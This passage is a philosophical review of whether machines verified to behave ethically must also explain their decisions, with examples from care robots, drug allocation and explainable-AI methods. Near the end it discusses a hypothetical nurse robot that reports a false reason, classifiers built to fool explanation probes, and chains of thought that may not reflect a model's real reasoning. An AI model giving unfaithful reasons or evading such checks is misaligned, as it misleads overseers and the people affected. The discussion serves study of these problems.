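which is true whenever p is above 0.1. Engineers could therefore prove that the robot always answers when it puts the chance of an emergency above 10%, provided the usefulness scores don't change. The hospital could offer families this guarantee as well as the explanations. It has the same form as Speith's subjective principles, and families could argue about whether 10% is low enough.

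### How much the argument supports

The argument supports only the weaker of Baum and colleagues' two claims, that explanation is one feasible supplement to verified behaviour. It shows at most that an observer needs some way to tell a reasonable mistake from a defect, such as an explanation or a technician's inspection of the robot.

They also write that in many areas people could not promote such machines in good conscience if nobody could understand the machines' reasons, however well they behaved. That may be true, but it is a different argument because it doesn't depend on the machines making mistakes.

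*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) makes the stronger claim that verified ethical behaviour "is not enough to establish justified trust" and that the system must also be able to explain its decisions. The wording closely follows the abstract of the 2018 paper by Baum and colleagues, which is not in the reference list, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for the claim.

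Dyoub and colleagues give little argument that verified conduct must also be explained. Most of their examples concern programs that learn from data and whose workings nobody can follow. A doctor who recommends surgery because of a program's prediction may have to defend the decision in court, and banks often have a legal duty to tell customers why they refused them credit. Dyoub and colleagues also mention the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where, by their account, an operator who didn't trust the automated system ignored its recommendation to shut down. Nobody had proved that any of these systems behaved ethically, so the examples don't show what a system with such a proof would lack if it couldn't explain itself. The doctor and the bank need explanations because they have to answer to other people, which would be true however well the program worked.

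A better argument comes from the kind of system that Dyoub and colleagues want to build. Their program learns ethical rules from cases that a trainer has judged, and adds them to the rules it already has. They are testing this approach on customer-service chatbots, where codes of conduct contain principles too general to settle particular cases. If engineers verify the program and it then learns a new rule, their proof may no longer hold.

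The program writes its rules in a logical language that people can read, and Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve any machine-generated rules. They cite an experiment in which participants could not work out a concept from the data on their own, but could apply it correctly once given the definition that a program of this kind had learned. This is good evidence that people can use machine-learned rules, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that verified conduct must also be explained, because engineers could repeat the verification whenever the rules changed.

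### Recourse, explanation and verification

Winikoff (2018), in *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, proposes three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system: recourse, explanation, and verification and validation. Trust here means appropriate trust, which people place in systems that deserve it and withhold from those that don't. Winikoff considers all three necessary but doesn't claim they are sufficient, and leaves out systems that continue to learn.

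Recourse here means a way for people to get compensation when a system harms them. Winikoff requires it because every system fails sometimes, and people need a safety net if they are to trust an imperfect system. Compensation might come through the courts or insurance. New Zealand already insures all residents and visitors against personal injury, and Winikoff suggests that a similar scheme could cover accidents with driverless cars. In an article for The Conversation, he explains that the courts may not be enough, because large multinational companies will make many of these systems and an injured person would have to take one of them to court.

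Unlike the other two prerequisites, recourse mainly reduces the family's loss if a care robot fails. It makes the robot less likely to abandon a patient only if it gives the makers a financial reason to be careful. Reducing the family's loss can make it more reasonable to rely on an imperfect robot, but only for harms that money can make up for.

Winikoff gives two main reasons for requiring explanations. One rests on a 1981 survey by Teach and Shortliffe of doctors' attitudes to programs that give medical advice. The doctors rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature, and they did not expect perfect accuracy. This is evidence of what doctors wanted from an adviser, which may differ from what would justify trusting a machine that acts by itself.

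The other, stronger reason is that a machine may find a good solution that people don't recognise as one. In The Conversation, Winikoff imagines software that assigns tasks to rescue workers after a disaster. An assignment may look odd to the person who receives it but be right for the whole operation. Unlike the care robot, which looks wrong because it has too little information, the rescue software looks wrong because it has more information than the rescuer. In both cases, observers may mistake a working system for a broken one.

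Winikoff requires verification because testing has limits. If a system could knowingly choose to harm someone, he wants strong assurance that it never will, or will do so only in well-understood conditions that people accept. He thinks people who would trust their lives to a system without this assurance trust it too much.

The prerequisites also support one another. Someone who claims compensation may have to show what went wrong, and the system's explanation can be part of the evidence. How much the explanation matters depends on the form of recourse. A daughter who sues the manufacturer over a defect needs to know why the robot left. If an insurance scheme pays for every injury regardless of cause, she may need to show only that her father was hurt.

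In The Conversation, Winikoff calls his prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had yet run experiments to test them. Such experiments could show whether people trust a machine more when it explains itself, but not whether they would be wrong to trust one that doesn't.

Designers also have to decide what an explanation should contain. Winikoff describes an experiment by Harbers with a simulated firefighter whose program had 26 goals and carried out 16 actions. People sometimes preferred to hear which goal an action served and sometimes which action it made possible, and no single rule for choosing explanations suited every case. More complete explanations are longer and harder to follow. The care robot also faces this problem, because Baum and colleagues leave open how to turn its graph into something useful to a patient or a relative.

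### What explanations add to machine ethics

Speith sets machine ethics the modest goal of making machines behave better than they otherwise would, without expecting perfection. Some mistakes are then inevitable, and explanations can help people learn from them. If the robot's program contains a mistyped weight, the programmer is probably responsible. If someone chose the weight deliberately but badly, the ethicist who designed the robot's principles is more likely responsible. If a sensor failed, engineers might add a safe mode for readings outside the normal range. Explanations could also reveal that the robot's estimates of urgency depend on something like a patient's way of speaking, which might unintentionally disadvantage older patients.

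Speith has another version of the scene in which a robot leaves a patient. The patient is about to die in intensive care, and the robot doesn't help. It later explains that it knew how serious the situation was but judged that its battery would not last, so it turned round and called a doctor. Speith thinks that people who hear this explanation and find it sensible should stop questioning the robot's moral capacities.

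But much of the reassurance comes from the robot having called a doctor. The hospital could require this in the specification, and engineers could prove that the robot always sends for help before it leaves a patient who may be dying. This would be better for the patient than an explanation afterwards. It would also give an observer less reason for suspicion, especially if the robot announced that help was on the way.

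Speith accepts that explanations can reduce acceptance, for instance when they show that a machine follows principles people reject. A hospital that wanted explanations only to calm families would therefore find that some don't. This doesn't count against explanations, because the aim is for people to accept machines to the right degree and not blindly.

Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, sorts the benefits of explainability into three groups. Explanations reduce some risks of machine ethics, such as unclear responsibility for a machine's actions. They strengthen some of the reasons for pursuing it, such as fairness, and they bring new advantages, such as better moral reasoning in later versions of the machine. Speith concludes that machine ethics needs explainability to reach its full potential. These are good reasons to build machines that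 can explain themselves, but a verified machine could deserve trust without reaching its full potential.

### Whether a certificate could replace the explanation

A defender of proof can reject the fourth step of the argument, because it assumes that the observer can judge only from the robot's behaviour. Suppose the daughter also has a certificate showing that the robot always makes the choice its principles favour, given its beliefs. She can then rule out the mistyped weight without any explanation. Any wrong choice must have come from a false belief, and even a conscientious nurse sometimes acts on one. On this view, the proof already covers reasonable mistakes.

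This is a strong reply to the argument as Baum and colleagues present it. Engineers verify a machine's choices relative to its beliefs because its information is imperfect, so imperfect information alone cannot make the proof inadequate.

However, the reply doesn't distinguish between a sensible estimate that turned out badly and one based on a broken battery gauge. The proof holds in both cases, but the daughter wants to know whether the robot's information was good this morning. Seeing the robot leave a man in distress gives her some reason to think it wasn't. The engineers issued the certificate before this happened, so they could not have taken it into account.

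Suppose, again with invented figures, that of every 100 departures that look wrong to a bystander, 60 follow from sensible decisions on limited information, 30 from faulty sensors and 10 from errors in the decision program. Without a certificate, the chance that the daughter has seen a sensible decision is 60%. The certificate rules out the 10 program errors, which raises that chance to 60 in 90, or about 67%, but still leaves a one in three chance that the robot's sensors are faulty.

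An explanation could help her with the rest. If the robot reports that its battery was at 8%, but the charging station recorded 80% when it arrived, the gauge is broken. But the explanation shows only what the robot believed, so somebody has to compare that belief with the facts. The explanation also has to report the robot's real reasons.

An explanation, like the proof, can be limited to the decision program. That program may be able to report that it believed the call wasn't urgent, but not why, because the belief came from a separate program that interprets sounds. Winikoff (2024), in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, notes that research on explainable AI concentrates on single components, such as a learning algorithm or a decision module, and calls for ways to explain systems made of several. The daughter needs an explanation that covers the component that went wrong,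 which may not be the one that made the decision.

She may not need it from the robot. A technician could compare the log with the charging station's records, or a run-time monitor could report that one of the proof's assumptions had failed. So the rejoinder shows that a general proof should come with some way to find out what happened in a particular case, but not that the robot must be able to explain itself.

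A single unexplained departure can matter even when robots of this type have answered 30,000 calls without a serious mistake. It barely changes the estimated failure rate, and that rate is a fair guide if the robot made a sensible decision that turned out badly, since its next decision will probably turn out better. But if the cause was a broken gauge, the fault will remain until someone repairs it. The daughter has to decide whether to leave her father with this robot tonight, and the fleet's record comes mostly from robots whose gauges work.

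## The case that people are owed reasons however well the machine behaves

In the arguments so far, explanation matters as evidence. The patient's daughter wanted the robot's reasons so that she could judge whether it was working properly, and anything else that settled the question would have served her equally well. Some philosophers think instead that whoever makes an important decision about people owes them an explanation, even if nobody doubts that the decision was right.

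Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and several patients who need it. It leaves the choice to a system that engineers have proved never violates its specification for allocating drugs. Suppose also that the specification is morally correct, that the system has all the relevant facts, and that everyone involved knows this. The system refuses the drug to one of the patients, a man with a daughter, and gives no reason.

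The person refused the drug cannot complain that the system may have made a mistake, so if he is still missing something, it isn't evidence of reliability. The proof has to concern only who gets the drug, because if refusing someone without a reason is itself wrong, a system that never did anything wrong would have given him one. Even with the proof, somebody still has to choose between policies that might be equally acceptable, such as favouring whoever has waited longest and drawing lots.

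### Defending one's own interests

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He could not have stayed out of trouble by following the rules, because he didn't know them, and he cannot contest the verdict. Vredenburgh says that he lacks "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities:

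- Representation: having a say in what the rules are.
- Agency: planning one's conduct to meet the rules.
- Accountability: getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. People have a strong interest in self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them that they can't realistically avoid, whether people or algorithms make the decisions.

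In the drug case, the proof meets the need for accountability, because there is no mistake to correct. It doesn't provide the other two abilities. The father might qualify next month if he had another scan or stopped smoking, but he has no way of knowing this. He also can't argue for drawing lots if he doesn't know that the hospital chooses patients by waiting time.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence of unfairness, which independent auditors could provide. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that a test score could be grounds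 for complaint. They would have needed to hear why the employers thought the test was relevant.

Vredenburgh proposes that institutions state their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and provide free access to experts, such as caseworkers, who can help people apply the rules. Tailoring an explanation to each person would cost too much, while a general explanation alone might be too vague to use.

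An Australian welfare scheme shows how useful it can be to know the general rule behind a decision. The government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she might receive a demand for money she didn't owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could spot such mistakes without further details of their own cases.

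A hospital could therefore meet this duty with a machine that explains nothing. The hospital could publish its rules and reasons and have a nurse discuss them with the father. A proof would help by showing that the system follows the published rules. With a neural network, the hospital might have to publish simplified rules that only approximate what the network does.

By contrast, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to one in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research (2025), they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes matter. Vredenburgh partly agrees, accepting that an explanation achieves little without a way to appeal, and that sometimes the better response to a complaint is to make the good less scarce.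 The father, for example, would certainly prefer a second course of the drug to an explanation.

### Power and authority

The duty Vredenburgh describes is owed to the person the decision affects. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. Good results are not enough to make power acceptable, and Lazar thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Those with power must also follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to use that power (authority). On Lazar's account, authority comes from the people's authorisation.

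Both requirements depend on publicity, which means that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they are met. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret system that keeps no record. The town did choose them, but none can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority.

Lazar also describes a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. Lazar thinks a community relying on opaque systems is in a similar position. The comparison is less persuasive for the hospital, because everybody knows that its system succeeds reliably. Following it is more like following an excellent doctor than an astrologer. Even so, the citizens in whose name a public hospital acts would not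 know what values they were supporting.

A proof could satisfy much of the publicity requirement. On Lazar's account, officials may show that a whole decision system meets the standards instead of explaining each decision. A public proof that the system follows published rules and treats similar patients alike would do this better than most hospital committees could. But it would not show who chose the rules, who authorised them to choose, or why they ranked patients as they did, so the people involved would have to explain that.

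Lazar also considers London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation, which draws on drugs such as lithium that work for unknown reasons. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that many other uses of power lack. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The hospital's choice lacks the third. A doctor prescribing lithium wants the patient to get better, but a hospital with one course of a drug has to refuse it to someone who wants it. Lithium's success therefore does little to show that the hospital may refuse the father without giving a reason.

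### Someone who can answer for the decision

The hospital might have a doctor review the system's recommendation and sign the refusal. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person in this role often needs the machine's reasons in order to be responsible for the decision.

In one thought experiment, a personnel manager called Herbert uses software that recommends rejecting an applicant, April, because she is a Black woman. An accreditation body has approved the software, so Herbert reasonably believes that it is fair and follows its advice. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. On a widely held view, people are morally responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Herbert is therefore not responsible for the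 discrimination, and if the developers did their best, perhaps nobody is, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. People take more care when others can blame them, and justice seems to require that April have someone to hold to account. Her case differs from that of a storm victim, who also has nobody to blame, because many people contributed to what happened to her. If the software had shown Herbert that April's university and postcode counted against her, he could have suspected that they were standing in for race.

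The need for reasons is greatest when the person and the machine disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April in his top three job candidates and the software doesn't. The software may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. He could follow the software only when it agrees with him, but then there would be no point in having it.

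This is a strong argument about real hiring software, but it depends on the possibility of error. A doctor who knows that the allocation system is never wrong has an excellent reason to follow it, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept in a footnote that a good track record can sometimes resolve a disagreement. A proof would resolve it more firmly. The father also doesn't need someone to blame for the allocation, since it didn't wrong him.

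The father may still need someone to vouch for the refusal. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. On this view, a refusal on a screen gives the father no reason to accept it until someone at the hospital vouches for it. The doctor could vouch for it because of the proof, without knowing why the system refused the father.

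### Acting on a verdict without understanding it

Whether the doctor should do so is a version of an older question about moral deference, which means adopting someone else's moral judgement without working out the reasons. People take a friend's word about train times, but it seems stranger to ask a friend whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt the answer.

Alison Hills defends an influential explanation of this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and summarises it in a later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013). People who defer may know what is right, but they lack moral understanding, which Hills defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of it and give one. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, in this case and in similar ones. Without this understanding, Hills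 thinks, people can do the right thing, but their action has no moral worth because they don't do it for the reasons that make it right. An example is a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because somebody said it was right.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and are right to. A couple planning a wedding might wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. A friend may be a better judge because the couple stand to gain from the answer. Sliwa thinks that something else is wrong in the cases that make deference look bad. If a man has to phone a friend to find out whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, it is disturbing that he doesn't already know.

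In *Moral Deference*, Enoch goes further and argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires them to defer. This duty applies to the doctor. Overruling a system that is never wrong, just to exercise independent judgement, would risk another patient's claim to the drug.

The two sides are closer than they look. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that deferring might almost always be right and still be less than ideal, because the fault would lie in the person's character rather than the act. Hills also grants that some people do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

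So the doctor may sign, but a doctor who doesn't understand the refusal cannot explain it to the father or judge a similar case when the system is down. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, consider the related risk that people who take moral advice from machines will lose the skill of moral judgement. But it's hard to see why the father would have a right to a doctor whose actions have moral worth in Hills's sense. The debate is about what makes someone a good moral agent, and it only indirectly supports a duty to explain decisions to the people they affect.

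### Whether the machine acts for the right reasons

If moral worth depends on reasons, one could also object to the machine itself. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, even if they choose the same targets as a conscientious soldier would. They compare such a weapon to a soldier who is indifferent to the people he kills but happens to obey the laws of war. Many people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier into battle.

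If this objection is sound, explanations won't answer it, because a machine that has no motives still has none after it prints a list of reasons. The system would also have no reasons of its own to withhold from the father. The reasons he hasn't been given are those of the people who wrote and approved its rules.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues use a less demanding notion of a reason. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on and may be false. For example, a person may eat spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron. On their account, a machine's motivating reasons include any information that plays the right part in producing its output, whether or not the machine is aware of anything. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also argue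 that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its own practical reasons.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tries to build such reasons into a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Programmers can make the program behave better by adding rewards for good outcomes, but this hides its moral priorities in the reward values. Dargasz adds a separate component that works with explicit reasons.

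The example is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The component can learn one rule that gives the robot a reason to rescue anyone in the water, and another that gives it a reason not to push anyone on the bridge off it. It can also learn which reason takes priority when the robot can't act on both. After a mistake, a "moral judge" tells the robot which reason it overlooked, and the robot adds or reorders its rules. Other components then make its movements fit its obligations. In the first experiments, with a program playing the judge, the robot learned its duties from this feedback and acted on them, though the tests also exposed limitations.

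Dargasz counts an action as morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. This robot could report which consideration decided its action, which is difficult to recover from rewards alone. But whether that was the right consideration depends on who is judging. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would call the push a serious wrong, even after learning that the robot had ranked rescue first.

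### Human opacity and the cost of giving reasons

One objection to all these demands is that human decisions are opaque too. People often make up their reasons afterwards, and nobody can inspect a committee member's brain. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether calls for transparent algorithms rest on a double standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations.

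The father's case doesn't require us to decide between them. Lazar points out that institutions can explain decisions without exposing anyone's private thoughts, by saying what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. If a committee of doctors had refused the father, he could reasonably have asked for all of this, and he can ask for the same when the hospital uses a machine. The objection works better against a demand for an account of every internal calculation. Vredenburgh adds that requirements on algorithms should be at least as strict as those on people, partly because explanations of algorithms can take fewer resources to produce.

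Demanding reasons may also do harm. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that greater openness had done little to restore public trust. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that officials who know the public will read everything they write may become evasive. C. Thi Nguyen has since argued that transparency is a form of surveillance. Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may invent reasons outsiders will accept, or stop acting on reasons only experts can appreciate.

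Nguyen raises a serious problem for the hospital. Doctors might see that one patient is much more likely to benefit from the drug but struggle to explain why. If they expect complaints, they may prefer a rule based on age or waiting time, which is easier to defend but worse for patients. Scrutiny doesn't affect software in this way, but it does affect the people who specify it, and they could make the same compromise when they write its rules.

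Vredenburgh and Lazar both suggest ways to limit the damage. An institution can keep a complex system and describe its rules in general terms, with experts to help people understand them. Where publicity would defeat the system's purpose, as when an army uses AI against an enemy (Lazar's example), the institution can explain itself privately to the public's representatives. Private explanation could also help if patients would exaggerate their symptoms once they knew the rules. It helps less with agency, since the father can't plan around rules that only an oversight panel has seen. A very simple description of a complex system can also mislead, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that institutions could exploit this to hide unfair decisions.

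### Which decisions call for reasons

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard for a cyclist and jolts its passenger. The passenger has nothing to appeal and no rule to plan around, and waiting to give a reason could have killed the cyclist. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept that a machine may decide alone under extreme time pressure, as in some driving, or when little is at stake, as with film recommendations. They don't extend this to lethal autonomous weapons because they think the stakes are too high.

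If the car's general policy puts its passengers' safety ahead of cyclists', it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. On Lazar's view, the public should be able to learn who chose this policy and why. The company can explain the policy once, before any car has to apply it.

Refusing the father the drug is at the other extreme. The stakes are high, there is time to talk, and he may be able to act on the answer. Vredenburgh's test is strictest for decisions that impose harms or withhold things to which people are entitled. When the stakes of such a decision are high, an opaque procedure is unacceptable if it gives people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. When institutions hand out benefits that nobody in particular is entitled to, more general explanations may be enough if they put everyone in an equally good position to compete. The explanation the father is owed therefore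 depends largely on whether he is entitled to treatment or only to a fair chance of getting it.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses a nurse robot that ignores a patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The team, which includes Dennis and Fisher, argues that there is no point in building machines that can refuse requests unless they can also give reasons that justify refusing.

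Under their proposal, the robot's reason for refusing determines whether the user may overrule it. Users may overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. They may also overrule one based on law or ethics, if they accept liability and can answer the robot's objections. If the robot refuses because it has more important work or might be damaged, they may overrule it only in an emergency. They may not overrule a refusal that protects other people, so the thirsty patient can't call the robot back. But if the robot says it has left for an emergency, he knows to ask someone else for water. The robot can tell him this without revealing anything about the other patient, who has a claim to privacy.

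## Whether a machine's stated reasons are its real ones

The proposed rules for machines that refuse requests let a patient in an emergency overrule a nurse robot that is protecting itself from damage, but not one that is protecting somebody else. The rules work only if the robot gives its real reason. If it left to protect its motors but said it was responding to a cardiac arrest next door, the patient would be denied the right to overrule it, and a convincing story would make it less likely that anyone found out.

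An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the decision. A persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and then it is hardly evidence of anything. Suppose, as before, that of every 100 departures that look wrong to a bystander, 60 are sensible decisions and 40 come from faults. Suppose also that the robot reports an emergency elsewhere after 95% of the sensible departures and 5% of the faulty ones. When the patient's daughter hears this report, the chance that she has seen a sensible decision rises from 60% to about 97%. If the robot instead gives the same report after 90% of the faulty departures, the chance rises only to 61%.

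Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that plausible explanations can replace evidence in computer security. An unsure colleague will often admit it, but current AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have a sound basis for their claims. People therefore need another way to check an explanation, and how well they can check it depends on how the system makes its decisions.

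### Reasons read from a log

BDI agents are the easiest case because their beliefs, goals and rules are explicit. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype of the button that Charisi and colleagues had suggested for care robots. It works with Gwendolen, the language whose programs engineers can verify directly. As the agent runs, it logs each new belief and goal, each rule whose condition holds, each choice of a rule and each action. The ward robot's log might contain these entries:

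1. The battery sensor reports 8%, and the agent adds this to its beliefs.
2. Room 2 calls. The agent adds this to its beliefs and forms an intention to respond.
3. The agent finds a rule that applies: if a room calls and the battery is below 10%, go and charge.
4. The agent selects that rule.
5. The robot sets off for the charging station.

When the daughter presses the button, the software works backwards from step 5. It traces the action to the rule that contained it, then traces the choice of that rule to the event that needed a response and the beliefs that met the rule's condition. The explanation would be that the robot left because it had selected the charging rule, and that it selected this rule because room 2 had called and it believed its battery was at 8%. The prototype stops there by default, but she could click on the belief to see that it came from a sensor.

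An explanation generated from the robot's log is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the log records the events that led to the action. The argument graph that Baum and colleagues propose has the same advantage. Mistakes can still occur when the software translates the log into English, using a dictionary that programmers write for each robot. If the dictionary translated "low charge" as "another patient needs help", the explanation would be false even though the log was correct. Inspectors can catch such mistakes by reading the dictionary.

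Omissions are harder to catch. By default, Gwendolen takes the first applicable rule in the order the programmer wrote them. Suppose the ward robot also has a rule to answer any call if its battery is above 5%. At 8% both rules apply, and the robot leaves only because the charging rule comes first in the file. The explanation that its battery was at 8% is true, but the daughter can't tell from it that the robot could have stayed.

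Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, also includes the agent's preferences, which he calls valuings. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched the card, the answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has better coffee, was out.
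- It preferred using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the system fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer is only that it had a card and preferred to use its own. The software produces this short answer by filtering a longer one, so it adds nothing that could be false.

If the daughter asked why the robot left instead of going in, she might hear that it preferred charging, which would at least tell her that it had a choice. But Winikoff's method infers a preference whenever an agent takes one available option over another. If the robot took the first rule in the file, and the programmer hadn't thought about the order, the preference would be made up. Engineers can avoid this by labelling the choice as one made in a fixed order, for which the method reports no preferences, but then the answer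 wouldn't mention that the robot could have stayed. A fully faithful answer would have to include the order of the rules.

The log also has to contain everything that affected the decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes sending all of a robot's information through the component that makes the decisions and builds the explanations. The design, which had not yet been built, would also let a robot explain what it cannot do. A nuclear inspector might ask why a rover can't go to a certain point in a waste store. The explainer would have the decision program try the instruction without moving the rover, and then report that the point is too close to a drum of waste. Because the answer comes from running the program that makes the real decisions, it is a test as well as an explanation, although unlike model checking it covers only one instruction.

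Explanations from a log go back no further than the robot's beliefs, so the architecture's designers suggest attaching the camera image when the rover reports an obstacle. The operator can then check the report, but the log still won't show why a neural network detected an obstacle in the image.

### Explanations of a learned controller

Suppose a neural network judges whether a call is urgent from its length, the loudness and pitch of the voice, and the time of day. The network has no written rules to log, so the usual solution is to use a second program to explain its decision afterwards. One common kind makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The program might then report that pitch mattered most.

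The formula is an approximation, and it can be a bad one. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets out the case against such methods before replying to it. Many popular methods give unstable explanations. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that some widely used methods for scoring each input's importance can do no better than random guessing at working out how a network behaves.

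A manufacturer could also exploit the approximation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built deliberately discriminatory classifiers that could detect the artificial inputs these explanation methods generate. The classifiers gave harmless answers to those inputs and discriminatory ones to real cases, so the explanations pointed to innocuous features.

An alternative is policy distillation, in which engineers train a simpler program, often a decision tree, to imitate the network. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question, until it reaches a decision. The questions and answers that led to the decision are the explanation. This can be short even if the whole tree is far too big to read, since 20 questions are enough to distinguish over a million cases.

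The explanation's value depends on whether the tree or the network controls the robot. If the network does, the tree is just another approximation. Suppose the two reach the same decision 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the tree explains a decision that the network didn't make, and even when they agree, the network may have reached the decision for a different reason. But if the hospital uses the tree to control the robot, the path through the tree is exactly how the robot decided, and engineers can verify the tree as well.

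In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural networks on several simple control tasks. One tree played a toy version of the video game Pong, and they proved that it never loses. The trees performed as well as the networks, but their inputs were a few meaningful quantities, such as the position and speed of the ball. A tree that tested individual pixels or sound samples would be just as faithful, but the daughter would learn nothing from its explanations.

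### The best defence of approximate explanations

Oh argues that an imperfect explanation can still legitimately provide knowledge. Scientists routinely learn from models they know to be simplified, such as a physicist's frictionless surface. They can learn from imperfect explanations too, provided they state the limits of an explanation and test what follows from it. For example, if a network predicts a disease accurately and an explanation produced afterwards picks out a particular protein, biologists can treat the protein's role as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory. If the experiments confirm that the protein contributes to the disease, it hardly matters that the explanation described the network imperfectly.

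This is a strong defence in science, where researchers want to understand the disease. Oh distinguishes this from understanding the model, and leaves out proprietary systems and generative ones such as language models. The daughter's question is about the model. If the explanation is that the robot ignored her father because his voice was steady, she wants to know whether that is why it left, and it doesn't help her that steady voices really are a sign of good health.

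People can also test explanations of a machine's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a language model will do when the input changes. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short computer program. An AI investigator suspected that the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

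Engineers could do the same on the ward. If the explanation is that the father's call was too quiet to count as urgent, they can play the recording louder and see whether the robot stays, without needing to understand the network. But a successful test shows only that loudness mattered, and something else may have mattered too. Karvonen and colleagues trust the individual experimental results but not the explanations the investigator builds from them, many of which probably miss an important cause.

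Looking inside the model has so far been less useful for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it whether particular changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than with only the text of the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour in 0.6% of the cases where changing the feature had a large effect.

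### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, and the answer may not depend on it, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

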